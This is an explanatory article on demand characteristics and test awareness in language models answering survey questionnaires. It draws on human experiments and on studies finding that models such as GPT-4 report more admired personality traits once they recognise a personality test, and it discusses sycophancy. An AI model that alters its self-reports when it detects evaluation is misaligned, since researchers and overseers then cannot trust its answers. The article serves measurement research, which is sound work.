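# Demand characteristics and test awareness when language models answer survey questionnaires

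## Demand characteristics, test awareness and how a model takes a questionnaire

Demand characteristics are cues in a study that let a respondent work out what the researcher is testing or which answer the researcher expects. A change in answers caused by these cues is called a demand effect. Psychologists developed the idea around 1960 for experiments on people. It now also matters for large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because researchers now give them questionnaires.

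Researchers give language models questionnaires for two reasons. Some want to measure the model's own values, political leanings and apparent personality. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) was an early attempt to measure personality with an established test and to check the scores for reliability and validity by the standards of human testing. Others want the model to stand in for people, for example by answering as a particular voter would, given a description of that voter. In both cases, the model's training text very probably contains similar questionnaires, so a prompt can carry cues about its purpose. Test awareness means a model's measurable ability to tell that a prompt is a test, and does not imply consciousness. Evidence for it may come from the model's answers, its reasoning text or its internal activity.

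### Orne's problem-solving participant

In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, Martin Orne (1962) describes looking for a task that people in a normal waking state would refuse or soon abandon, so that he could compare a hypnotist's control over people with that of any experimenter. He could not find one. Subjects gave up their watches and received some 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions. The experimenter gave up first, after five and a half hours. Most subjects kept going for hours even when a card instructed them to tear every finished sheet into at least 32 pieces. In interviews afterwards, they readily explained the task, for instance as an endurance test. Orne concedes that these were informal trials with three or four people to a group, but an anecdote of his points the same way. When he asked acquaintances to do five push-ups, those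 who had agreed to do him a favour asked "Why?", while those who had agreed to take part in an experiment asked "Where?"

Orne argued that subjects care whether the study succeeds, so they try to work out its true purpose and respond in a way that supports the hypothesis. He called the sum of the cues that convey the hypothesis "demand characteristics". These cues include campus rumours, the recruitment notice, the laboratory, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. If a test is given twice with a treatment in between, for example, any student can see that the experimenter expects a change. A language model has no access to campus rumours or the experimenter's manner, so its cues come from the wording and the procedure, interpreted in light of whatever it learned in training.

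Two more of Orne's claims matter for models. A cue's effect depends on how the respondent perceives it, so a study whose purpose is obvious to psychology undergraduates may be opaque to army recruits. A stronger cue also need not have a stronger effect. Orne suspected that cues are most potent when they convey the purpose "effectively but not obviously". When the expectation is blatant, subjects tend to try so hard to be honest that the bias can reverse.

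He also thought that no experiment could be free of such cues, and that researchers should therefore vary them on purpose. He and Karl Scheibe did this with sensory deprivation, where people left alone in bare, silent rooms had reported strange effects. Participants in both groups spent four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich. One group signed release forms and had a red panic button, while the other was told they were controls. The groups differed in the predicted direction on 13 of 14 measures, though only six differences were significant even at the lenient 10% level. Much of the research on models likewise keeps the task fixed and changes only the material around it.

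### From noticing a cue to changing an answer

Researchers soon proposed alternatives to Orne's helpful subject. Milton Rosenberg argued that people arrive at an experiment afraid of being judged badly and answer to avoid it. Stanley Milgram, whose subjects kept delivering what they believed were electric shocks, thought participants mostly obey. Textbooks have since settled on four roles, which Scribbr's student guide *Demand Characteristics* lists: the good subject, who tries to confirm the hypothesis; the negative subject, who tries to refute it; the apprehensive subject, who gives the most respectable answer; and the faithful subject, who tries to act as if the hypothesis were unknown.

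The evidence that the four roles are distinct types of people is poor. In *The Person Behind the Look*, Rosnow and Rosenthal describe how Harold Sigall, Elliot Aronson and Thomas Van Hoose tested whether subjects would rather help the experimenter or look good, by making compliance with the hypothesis reflect badly on them. The subjects chose to look good. John Adair and B. S. Schachter modified the procedure and found that subjects chose to help, but another team then found that they chose to look good. In *Positive Self-Presentation*, Larry Christensen reviewed attempts to validate the four roles, concluded that none had conclusive support, and proposed that people chiefly want to present themselves well. It seems safest to treat the roles as names for directions in which an answer can shift, and in that sense they also apply to a model.

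Rosnow and Rosenthal argue that a cue changes an answer only if the respondent receives it, is motivated to act on it, and is capable of acting on it. Someone who gave the most extreme rating before the treatment, for example, cannot go any further afterwards. Corneille and Lush (2023), in *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article*, offer a more detailed framework. Its first level is knowledge of the hypothesis, which a respondent may have guessed correctly, guessed wrongly, or not thought about at all. The second is motivation, either to comply or to react against what the study seems to want. A respondent who has the hypothesis backwards may undermine it by trying to comply or support it by trying to resist, so the direction of a shift does not show what the respondent thought the hypothesis was. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*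 finds that demand effects in people are small on average but vary widely between studies, and these combinations of knowledge and motivation may be part of the reason.

The third level is strategy. People may fake a response, deliberately imagine their way into it, or exert what Corneille and Lush call phenomenological control, producing a genuine experience without realising that they are doing so. This level concerns what people feel, which a model's questionnaire answers cannot show. The other two levels can be studied through a model's behaviour, namely what information its output shows it has picked up and which way its answers then go.

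### Four things a respondent may know

Corneille and Lush ask whether the respondent knows the hypothesis. For questionnaires that is too coarse, since a respondent can know a good deal without knowing any hypothesis. Four pieces of knowledge need separating:

- that this is a test, so that someone will score or study the answer;
- what the test measures, for example proneness to worry;
- what the researcher predicts, for example that models will report less worry than people do;
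- which answer people admire, or which one the person asking wants.

Each can occur without the others. A respondent may recognise a psychological test without knowing which trait it measures, and a researcher may predict an answer she does not want. Zizzo (2009), writing about experiments in economics, defines demand effects as changes in behaviour caused by cues about what behaviour is appropriate. He argues that what matters is how those cues relate to the study's real objective, and that they usually do harm only when they push behaviour in the direction the researcher predicts. On that view, a respondent who wants to seem calm is mainly a problem for a researcher who predicts calm. That holds for a comparison between conditions, but when the score itself is the result, as in a personality profile of a model, a push in any direction distorts it.

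The last item on the list covers socially desirable responding and sycophancy, which often coincide. Socially desirable responding means choosing answers that look good by common social standards. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift toward the views or wishes of the particular person asking. If a user says he despises cheerful people, describing oneself as cheerful is still socially desirable, but a sycophantic model would tend to avoid it.

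Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements whatever their content, requires none of the four. Researchers separate it from socially desirable responding with reverse-coded items, worded so that agreement lowers the trait score. On a scale for neuroticism, the Big Five personality trait of being anxious and easily upset, agreeing with "I get stressed out easily" raises the score and agreeing with "I am relaxed most of the time" lowers it. A respondent who simply agrees will endorse both statements, while one who wants to look good will reject the first and endorse the second.

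### Giving a questionnaire to a model

A prompt for a chat model usually has a system prompt, which holds standing instructions, and a user prompt, which holds the question. The researcher puts the questionnaire's instructions, the item and the answer scale into these prompts. *CAPE* (2025) uses Likert items, which are statements rated on an ordered scale. It turns each Big Five item into a second-person statement ("You {Item}") with five lettered options from "Very Accurate" downward, scored 5 to 1, or 1 to 5 for reverse-coded items. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) stays closer to the original wording of a values questionnaire, uses the question "How much like you is this person?", and runs every item with the options in both orders.

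The next decision is how much of the questionnaire to show the model at once, which is directly relevant to demand characteristics. *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025), a software framework for such studies, distinguishes three arrangements. Single-item presentation puts each question in a new context, without earlier questions or answers. Sequential presentation asks the questions one after another in a single conversation. A battery puts all the questions in one prompt, and the model answers them together. The number of items in one prompt is the batch size.

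With 16 questions and the model Llama-3.3-70B, Kreutner and colleagues needed one call and 723 input tokens (word fragments) per simulated person when they asked the questions as a battery, against 16 calls and 4,288 tokens when they asked them one at a time. The battery answers also matched the spread of real answers within subgroups about 8% better, although some smaller models did worse. Kreutner and colleagues recommend the battery as the default for studies with long descriptions of respondents. This advice is less suitable for researchers worried about demand, because a battery also gives the model the most evidence of what the questionnaire is about. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, found that five items were enough for several models to identify a personality survey. Differences between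 small and large batches can also have causes other than recognition. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which compares a whole questionnaire in one prompt with one item per prompt, warns that in long prompts some models may ignore part of the text or attend less to each item.

Then the researcher has to get an answer out. A model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next token, and one method reads those probabilities directly. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) did this for Llama models with the fixed sentence "The answer would be {N}", once for each of five options. The score of an option k comes from the summed log probabilities of its tokens:

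log P(k) = Σₜ log p(tokenₜ | prompt, earlier tokens)

Other methods let the model generate an answer, either restricted to the permitted options or in free text that a second step classifies. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods over 32 million simulated responses. It reversed the options and switched between full text and letters, then measured whether the answers agreed, on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In the largest models (32 to 70 billion parameters), agreement was 0.74 for answers restricted to the permitted options and 0.27 for first-token probabilities. A study of demand effects therefore has to use the same method throughout, or a difference caused by the method may be mistaken for a change in the model's answers.

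Some researchers also have the model write a justification before its answer, as *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) does in one condition. Unlike a number alone, the justification may mention the purpose of the study, but writing it can also change the answer.

A prompt can have a model answer a questionnaire as itself or as a persona. "As itself" means only that the prompt assigns no other identity. A persona prompt describes a person, and the model answers as that person. Persona prompts differ in what they disclose. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) supplies country, gender, age, education and type of residence, and deliberately leaves out the name and definition of whatever the items measure. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) opens its prompt with "You are completing psychological questionnaires as a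 person with the following responses" and then names the scale. Comparing results from the two designs therefore also means comparing two levels of purpose disclosure, which is how much the respondent is told about what the questionnaire measures or what the study is about.

### One item under four prompts

Suppose a model, answering as itself, repeatedly rates the statement "I get stressed out easily" from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate), each time in a fresh context.

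| Sentence added to the item | What it states | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing beyond the item and the scale | All four kinds of knowledge |
| "This is a personality test." | That this is a test, and roughly what it measures | The trait, the prediction, the admired answer |
| "We predict that language models will report getting stressed easily." | The prediction | Whether the researcher hopes to be right |
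| "Please answer so as to make a good impression." | That the researcher wants an admired answer | Which answer that is |

The bare item is the baseline, but it still contains cues. Its short first-person statement and five-point accuracy scale are the standard format of published personality inventories, and a model may respond to that format alone. A low rating on the bare item could therefore already include a demand effect.

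The sentence "This is a personality test" doesn't indicate that calm is better than stress. If adding it lowers a model's rating on an item about stress, the model probably inferred that the item measures neuroticism and that people view low neuroticism favorably. But any added sentence might have changed the rating, and only a control sentence unrelated to testing can rule that out.

The stated prediction deliberately runs against social desirability. Orne's good subject would raise the rating to confirm it. A lower rating could reflect either a wish to look good or the overcorrection that Orne suspected when cues become blatant. If the researcher had predicted calm, helpfulness and self-presentation would both have lowered the rating, making their effects indistinguishable.

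A model that tries to make a good impression when asked is following an explicit instruction. *The Effects of Demand Characteristics on Research Participant Behaviours in Non-Laboratory Settings* points out that the original accounts of demand characteristics concerned responses to a researcher's implicit preferences instead. The request is still useful as a check on capability, the last link in Rosnow and Rosenthal's chain. If the rating does not drop even on request, its failure to drop after "This is a personality test" shows very little about whether the model recognised the test.

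Recording only a model's most likely answer can also hide a shift. In an invented example, a model shown the bare item gives ratings 1 to 5 the probabilities 0.10, 0.50, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.03, an average of 2.48. When "This is a personality test" comes before the item, the probabilities become 0.25, 0.50, 0.15, 0.08 and 0.02, an average of 2.12. The most likely answer is 2 both times, so a researcher would report no effect despite the 0.36-point drop in the average.

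Such a drop means something different when the model answers as a persona. Suppose the model is playing a 45-year-old nurse, and her rating falls once the prompt mentions a personality test. Real nurses may well shade their answers in the same situation, and if they do, the drop is good simulation. It is an error only if it differs from how people respond to the same sentence, and checking that requires data from people.

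## How people respond when told what a study is about

To measure a demand effect in people, researchers usually tell a random group of respondents what the study is about and compare their answers with everyone else's. If stating the hypothesis outright hardly changes the answers, respondents who merely guess it are unlikely to bias the results much. Several large tests of this kind have appeared since 2018. They took place online, so respondents had little besides the wording from which to infer the study's purpose, much as a model does.

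### Disclosing the hypothesis in political surveys

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five published experiments with more than 12,000 respondents and told some of them what the researchers were looking for. The experiments used:

- a news article about a white supremacist group that wants to hold a rally, which in one version stresses the group's right to free speech;
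- a choice between two news items from Fox News, MSNBC or USA Today, to see whether partisans prefer an outlet friendly to their party;
- a job application under a stereotypically white or African American name;
- a scenario in which the United States considers force against a country developing nuclear weapons, which either is or is not a democracy;
- a welfare recipient who either had an accident at work or has no wish to find a job.

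Without any disclosure, four of the five gave results close to the originals. The exception was the job application, where the name made no difference.

The first three surveys recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Its workers take many surveys and need good approval ratings, so researchers had suspected they were especially keen to please. The survey company Qualtrics supplied the respondents for the other two.

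| Survey | Source of respondents | Number | Experiments | What some respondents learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mechanical Turk | 1,395 | Rally, news | A hint, or the hypothesis |
| 2 | Mechanical Turk | 1,635 | Job application, news | One of two opposite predictions |
| 3 | Mechanical Turk | 1,874 | Nuclear weapons, welfare | The hypothesis, with or without a bonus |
| 4 | Qualtrics, partisans only | 2,374 | News | The hypothesis, with or without a bonus |
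| 5 | Qualtrics, national quotas | 5,550 | Rally, nuclear weapons, welfare | The hypothesis, with or without a bonus |

In the news experiment, respondents given the hint read that the researchers wanted to measure whether the outlet affects what people choose to read. Those given the explicit version also read that the researchers were interested in outlets friendly to the reader's own party. In the second survey, some respondents read that the researchers expected people to choose friendly outlets because people seek out agreeable information. Others read that the researchers expected people to choose critical outlets because people like to be open-minded. Using opposite predictions helps distinguish compliance from preference. A Republican who picks Fox News after reading the first prediction may be complying or may simply like Fox News, but one who switches to MSNBC after reading the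 second is probably complying. Respondents offered the bonus would receive 25 cents if their answers supported the stated theory.

Mummolo and Peterson then asked whether disclosure changed the treatment effect, which is the difference in answers between people who saw one version of the material and people who saw the other:

demand effect = (treated − control, among the informed) − (treated − control, among the uninformed)

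As an invented example, if the free-speech article raised support for the rally by 10 points among readers who weren't told what the study was about and by 13 points among those who were, the demand effect would be the 3-point difference.

Disclosing an experiment's purpose made respondents more likely to identify it, but many still could not identify a hypothesis they had read minutes earlier. After each experiment, respondents picked its purpose from a list of six or seven. On average, 33% of uninformed respondents picked correctly. In the rally experiment, the hint raised the rate by 6 percentage points and the explicit statement raised it by 14. In the first news experiment, the gains were 5 and 19 points.

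Disclosure alone did not increase the treatment effect in any of the experiments. It may have reduced the effect in the first news experiment, but that result was borderline and did not recur in the second survey. Among Mechanical Turk workers offered the bonus, the effect of calling the country a democracy grew by 14 percentage points, and the welfare effect grew by 5 points, a borderline result. The bonus had no detectable effect on the Qualtrics respondents, or on average across all the experiments that included it.

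Mummolo and Peterson added the bonus to find out whether respondents are unwilling or unable to confirm a hypothesis, and they conclude that respondents are mostly unable. The 14-point shift fits that conclusion poorly, because some Mechanical Turk workers evidently could confirm a hypothesis when paid to. Without the money, they presumably saw no reason to do so. Inability better explains the behavior of the Qualtrics respondents, since the disclosures hardly improved their guesses about the study's purpose.

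A third of the uninformed group identified the hypothesis anyway, so the baseline may already contain a demand effect. To check, Mummolo and Peterson looked at how people who had correctly guessed the purpose of the first experiment behaved in the second. The treatment effect was 6 points larger among these good guessers, with a standard error of 4, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Even if the whole difference were a demand effect, it would raise the average treatment effect by only two to three points, from roughly 18 to 21, because good guessers made up only about 38% of the sample. They then reduced each of 40 treatment effects from an earlier replication project by three points. Two lost statistical significance, and four changed sign, but none of those four had been significant to begin with.

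These results concern differences between groups and are much less informative about the level of an answer, such as a personality or values score. If disclosure raised support for the rally by ten points whichever article people read, subtracting one article group's support from the other's would remove the shift, and the estimated demand effect would be zero. Mummolo and Peterson also treat socially desirable responding as a separate matter, and allow that hiding a study's purpose may still be worthwhile for that reason.

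More recent work on group comparisons found similar results. Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,254 people through Prolific, a website that supplies study participants, for *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*. The experiments used a money-sharing game, a moral dilemma and an exercise meant to change attitudes toward a group. Reading the hypothesis changed participants' beliefs about what the researchers expected, but the researchers found no evidence that it changed participants' behaviour, judgments or attitudes.

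### Pushing answers up and down

De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, offer a way to bound the error in a particular estimate, which a null result like this can't do. They push some respondents toward higher answers and others toward lower ones, and use the two averages as a range for what people would have done with no wish to please the researcher.

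They push participants either weakly or strongly. The weak push states an expectation, such as "We expect that participants who are shown these instructions will invest more" (or less) than they normally would. The strong push is a personal request that begins "You will do us a favor if you" and asks the person to give, invest or do more or less than they normally would.

A hypothetical example from de Quidt and colleagues shows why random assignment does not solve the problem. In a dictator game, one person decides how much of a sum to give to another, who has no say. Suppose a man with $10 would naturally give $4 whether or not the recipient knows that he is choosing. When the instructions mention that the recipient knows, he infers that the researcher wants generosity and gives $5. When they mention that the recipient doesn't know, he infers that the researcher wants selfishness and gives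 nothing. The researcher reports that the recipient's knowledge has a $5 effect, although the true effect is zero. Randomisation cannot remove this error because the difference in instructions causes the difference in what he thinks the researcher wants.

Write T for the average natural answer in the treated group, meaning the answer people would give with no wish to please, and C for the same thing in the control group. T⁺ and T⁻ are the treated group's averages after a push up and a push down, and C⁺ and C⁻ are the control group's. The method depends on two assumptions:

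- *Monotonicity*: compared with the ordinary study, a push up does not lower the average answer and a push down does not raise it.
- *Bounding*: the natural answer lies between the two pushed answers, so T⁻ ≤ T ≤ T⁺ and C⁻ ≤ C ≤ C⁺.

The researcher wants T − C. Given Bounding, that difference is smallest if T is as low as it can be (T⁻) while C is as high as it can be (C⁺). It is largest if T equals T⁺ and C equals C⁻. Therefore

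T⁻ − C⁺ ≤ T − C ≤ T⁺ − C⁻

The width of this interval is (T⁺ − T⁻) + (C⁺ − C⁻), so the more respondents change their answers when pushed, the less the researcher can conclude.

Take an invented survey in which the treated group reads an article before rating its support for a policy from 0 to 100.

| Group | Pushed down | No push | Pushed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 47 | 50 | 52 |
| Treated (read the article) | 56 | 60 | 61 |

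The ordinary estimate of the article's effect is 60 − 50 = 10 points. The lower bound is 56 − 52 = 4 and the upper bound is 61 − 47 = 14, so even in the worst case the article raised support. If a more forceful request moves the control group between 41 and 57 and the treated group between 50 and 66, the bounds become 50 − 57 = −7 and 66 − 41 = 25, and the researcher no longer knows whether the article raised or lowered support. Neither pair of bounds includes sampling error.

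A gentle push therefore gives a more useful answer, but only if it outweighs the cues already in the study. De Quidt and his co-authors model a respondent who believes to some degree, between −1 and +1, that the researcher wants a high answer, and who shades the answer in proportion to that belief. A cue of strength *p* is one that he thinks is informative with probability *p* and otherwise meaningless. If the study's own cues suggest "high" with strength 0.3 and the push suggests "low" with strength *p*, his combined belief is

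(0.3 − *p*) / (1 − 0.3*p*)

With *p* = 0.6, the belief is about −0.37, and he answers below his natural level, as the method requires. With *p* = 0.2, the belief is about +0.11, so he still thinks the researcher wants a high answer. His "pushed down" answer is then above his natural one and cannot be used as a lower bound.

Bounding can fail in other ways. If respondents do the opposite of what the researcher wants, their upper and lower bounds are reversed, although the average responses can still give valid bounds when only a few people do this. People who are used to being misled by researchers may dismiss the push as a trick. A push may also change how people see the task, and therefore what they would naturally do. Researchers cannot observe the natural answer, so they cannot directly test the assumption that it lies between the bounds.

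### How far people moved

De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth ran seven online experiments with about 19,000 participants and 11 standard tasks from economics. With the weak push, the gap between people pushed up and people pushed down averaged 0.13 standard deviations and was not statistically significant in most tasks. With the strong push, the gap averaged about 0.6 and ranged from 0.23 to 1.06. In a dictator game with one real dollar, people gave 38 cents after the weak push up and 32 after the weak push down. After the strong pushes, they gave 43 and 25 cents.

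Pushing participants to work more or less can also put bounds on a treatment effect. Participants pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes, some for a fixed fee and others for an extra cent per 100 points. The extra pay raised effort by 0.69 standard deviations on the ordinary estimate. Weak pushes gave bounds of 0.67 and 0.75, and strong pushes gave bounds of 0.23 and 1.21. The 0.23 bound shows that effort was still higher with the extra pay when participants receiving it were asked to work less and those without it were asked to work more.

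A researcher who wants a single figure instead of a range can push the treated and control groups in the same direction, so that both hold similar beliefs about what she wants. Versions of this correction changed the estimate for the key-pressing task by less than 10%. The correction works fully only if the push overrides whatever people had already guessed and both groups respond to it equally. The groups did not respond equally to the strong push here, so de Quidt and his co-authors had to average the upward and downward versions.

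Very few people did the opposite of what they were asked. In a separate experiment, about 1,000 participants did the same task twice, first with no request to respond in a particular way and then with a strong one. Roughly 65% changed their responses in the requested direction, 30% did not change them and 5% changed them in the opposite direction.

de Quidt and colleagues think the weak push is enough for most studies, since an explicit statement of what the researcher expects should be more informative than the hints in a typical design. They compared it with five earlier laboratory studies of the dictator game. Four had varied how anonymous the giver was, and one, in Sierra Leone, had varied whether a white foreigner was in the room. Giving differed by about 21% on average across these manipulations, against 17% between the two weak pushes and 42% between the two strong ones. They call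 this encouraging. It also means that the weak range was slightly narrower than the average effect it might need to cover, though anonymity can change giving for reasons unrelated to the researcher's wishes.

### Who is asking, and who is paying

A consent form may tell respondents who is running and funding a study. Mummolo and Peterson describe an experiment by White and colleagues, who varied the researcher's apparent race and gender in the consent form. This had no discernible effect on the results of the experiments that followed. In the Sierra Leone study, the foreigner's presence did change how much people gave. The two findings are compatible because a person in the room is a stronger cue than a name on a form.

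If respondents know that a drug company or a political party is paying for a survey, they may infer which answer the sponsor wants, and they may also trust the survey more or less. White and colleagues varied the researcher's identity, and Mummolo and Peterson varied the stated purpose, so neither result shows that naming a sponsor is harmless. An experiment on sponsorship would have to change only the funder and keep the purpose fixed.

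### Why a small average can hide large effects

*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combines 252 effect sizes from 52 studies in which researchers manipulated what participants knew about the hypothesis. On average, answers moved toward the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.31). The effect in a new study is likely to fall within a wider range, with a prediction interval from −0.46 to 0.89.

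The difference comes from how much the effects vary. Their standard deviation is 0.28 between studies and 0.18 within them, which combine to √(0.28² + 0.18²) ≈ 0.33. Going two standard deviations either side of the mean of 0.21 gives nearly the published interval. If the effects follow a bell curve with that spread, about a quarter of them are below zero, meaning that people who know the hypothesis are less likely to confirm it. Demand can therefore hide a real effect as well as create a false one, and a researcher cannot correct for it by subtracting 0.21.

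Some of the variation in people's responses depends on whether they notice the cue. If a fifth of respondents notice it and each shifts by half a standard deviation, the average shift is 0.1 standard deviations. If everyone noticed it, the average shift would be five times as large. In a panel chosen to represent the American population, about 65% of participants failed an attention check that 10% of Mechanical Turk workers failed. de Quidt and colleagues found that the attentive members of that panel responded significantly more to deliberate demand cues. Inattention reduces demand effects somewhat, but it also weakens the effect of the treatment the researcher wanted to study.

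Motivation varies separately from knowledge, as Corneille and Lush also argue. The weak and strong pushes changed people's stated beliefs about the hypothesis by similar amounts, yet the strong one moved their answers more than four times as far. In the model, this happens because a request for a favour leaves people more certain of what the researcher wants, which a yes-or-no question about the hypothesis would not pick up. It seems at least as likely that being asked a favour gives people a reason to act on what they know. The direction of the push also mattered in the dictator game, where people gave 28 cents without any push. A request to give more raised that by 15 cents, while a request to give less lowered it by only 3, perhaps because few people want to look stingy even as a favour. Women responded somewhat more than men to the strong push.

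The effect also depends on how easily a respondent can change the answer. The strong push produced a gap of 0.78 standard deviations in the key-pressing task without extra pay and 0.23 with it, probably because people already working hard for money have less effort to spare. Some hypotheses are also hard to support on purpose. A respondent who sees only one version of a news article has to work out what the other version contained before she can tell whether a high or a low rating would confirm the theory. She doesn't have this difficulty with a question about her own feelings if the researcher has just told her what she is supposed to feel.

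In research on facial feedback, the idea that smiling can make a person feel happier, participants may report the emotions they think the researchers expect. In the preprint *Demand characteristics moderate, but do not fully account for, the effects of facial feedback*, students in the United States and Kenya posed happy, angry and neutral faces and then reported their emotions. The researchers told some students that the poses should influence their emotions and told others that the poses should not. Coles, Gaertner and colleagues (2023) report six experiments on the question in *Fact or Artifact?* and conclude that demand characteristics and participants' own beliefs can alter the effect but do not fully explain it.

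People tend to give more to one identified victim than to victims described by statistics. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth cite work by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic in which this difference disappeared once the experimenter told people about it. Participants may have wanted to please the researcher, or they may have decided to correct an inconsistency once they learned they were prone to it. Either motive would produce the same change in donations.

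Readers of published studies often cannot tell which results are vulnerable to demand characteristics. Olivier Klein and his co-authors examined the method sections of experiments in two leading psychology journals and found that these sections usually contained very little or no information about likely sources of demand.

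## Personality scores when a model recognises the questionnaire

The survey experiments on people told participants the study's purpose and checked whether their answers changed. Salecha and colleagues mostly left the purpose unstated and instead varied how much of a personality test a language model could see at once. The models described themselves more flatteringly as they saw more of the test. Their 2024 paper was the first systematic study of this effect. Newer models have since replaced all the ones it covers, and it is an open question how far its figures apply to current models.

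### The batch-size experiment

Salecha and colleagues used a public Big Five inventory of 100 items, each rated from 1 to 5, with instructions close to those that human respondents get. They showed the items in batches of different sizes, each in a fresh context, and asked for exactly one number per item. They tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, with 30 runs per model for the comparison between models.

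People generally admire high scores on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, and low scores on neuroticism. Socially desirable responding should therefore raise four scores and lower the fifth, which is what happened with GPT-4:

| Trait | 1 item per prompt | 20 items per prompt | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 |
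| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | 1.11 |

The average change was 0.82 points, or 1.20 human standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's scores differ. If scores follow a bell curve, the rise of 0.89 standard deviations in extroversion would take an average person to about the 81st percentile, and the rise of 1.42 in conscientiousness would take them to the 92nd. Aadesh Salecha told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that the model was like an average person who after five questions is "suddenly in the 90th percentile for extroversion". This overstates the change in extroversion a little and fits conscientiousness better.

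The paper's abstract reports a change of 1.20 for GPT-4 and 0.98 for Llama 3, but the GPT-4 figure compares 1 item with 20 and the Llama 3 figure compares 1 item with 10. Between 1 and 10 items, GPT-4's scores changed by 1.06, which is close to Llama 3's change.

| Model | Change from 1 to 10 items (human standard deviations) | Identified a personality survey from five items |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.06 | Over 90% |
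| Llama 3 70B | 0.98 | Over 90% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.62 | Over 90% (one figure for Claude 3) |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.48 | 45% |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.37 | Not reported |
| PaLM 2 | 0.36 | 55% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.29 | Over 90% (one figure for Claude 3) |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.18 | Not reported |

Salecha and colleagues conclude that larger and more recent models are more biased. That holds within each company's range, for example from Llama 2 to Llama 3 or from Haiku to the larger Opus, but not between companies, since Claude 3 Haiku's scores moved less than those of the much older text-davinci-002. The changes in this table are averages of absolute differences, so they show how far a model's scores moved but not the direction for each trait.

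The paper says all the experiments were run between August and December 2023, but the Claude 3 versions it lists are dated February 2024, so at least the Claude runs must have come later.

### From recognition to a changed answer

The percentages in the last column come from a separate test in which the models had to identify the source of a few randomly chosen items. Salecha and colleagues think the scores shift because the models recognise the questionnaire.

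The comparison between models is only weak evidence for this. GPT-4 and Llama 3 recognised the survey and their scores shifted a lot, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 recognised it about half the time and their scores shifted less. But if the figure for Claude 3 covers Haiku, then Haiku recognised the survey twice as often as GPT-3.5 and its scores still shifted less. More capable models also differ from weaker ones in many other ways, including how well they understand the items. And a model that can name a questionnaire when asked has not necessarily identified it while filling it in, and the experiment did not measure recognition during the ratings.

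Batch size affects recognisability, but a larger batch also lengthens the prompt and puts each item beside others that may affect how the model interprets it. By the tenth item, the context also contains nine of the model's own ratings. A model that has just described itself as diligent and kind may keep giving similar ratings, whether or not anything in the prompt marks the items as a test.

The single-item condition is the best evidence that scores can shift without other items, earlier ratings or a much longer prompt. Salecha and colleagues told the model that it was completing a Big Five personality survey and then showed it one item. GPT-4's scores moved toward the socially desirable ends of the scales by roughly as much as when it saw five items at once without being told they were from a survey.

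They may still contribute to the shift in larger batches. GPT-4 already identified the survey more than 90% of the time from five items, yet its average change kept growing, from 1.06 standard deviations at 10 items to 1.20 at 20. The extra items may have made recognition more certain, or something else in the longer prompt may have increased the change. The condition also shows that *telling* GPT-4 about the survey (purpose disclosure) changes its answers, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 works out the purpose unaided and then responds in the same way.

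Salecha and colleagues do not report a control sentence of similar length on an unrelated subject, and they show the result for GPT-4 only. Naming the survey might also have affected the answers for a reason other than self-presentation. "I get stressed out easily" is an odd statement to put to a chatbot without context, and the survey's name makes clear what sort of answer is expected.

Paraphrasing the items by hand left the shift about the same, as did reordering them in three ways. The shift also persisted at temperatures from 0, the setting with the least randomness, to 1.2. The paraphrasing result makes it unlikely that the models were reciting answers they had memorised for the original wording. But a paraphrased item about stress is still obviously about stress, so paraphrasing does little to conceal what the test measures.

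*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* describes a more drastic rewrite, which replaced words that give the trait away with descriptions of behaviour. For example, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". The researchers rewrote a 44-item Big Five test and a 40-item values test in this way, and gave the original and rewritten versions to eight open models. The models were worse at matching the rewritten items to traits, but kept much of their ability to do so. On an accuracy index where 1 is perfect, their scores fell from 0.85 to 0.68 on the personality items and from 0.70 to 0.63 on the values items.

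The models' answers changed too. On the original personality test, the trait an item belonged to explained 49% of the variation in a model's ratings. On the rewritten test it explained 24%, and the figure fell in all eight models. On the values test it fell from 53% to 43%, which could be chance. So the obviousness of an item does influence how a model rates it. However, the experiment measured how much ratings depended on the trait, and a model could give more varied ratings to items on one trait without describing itself less flatteringly. The evidence that recognising a trait leads a model to give the admired answer still comes mainly from GPT-4's single-item result.

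### Why reverse coding halved the shift

If a model agrees more readily with any statement as the batch of questionnaire items grows, its scores on admired traits will rise even without social desirability bias. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* reports this kind of agreement in earlier models, which often answered yes to both "I am introverted" and "I am extraverted".

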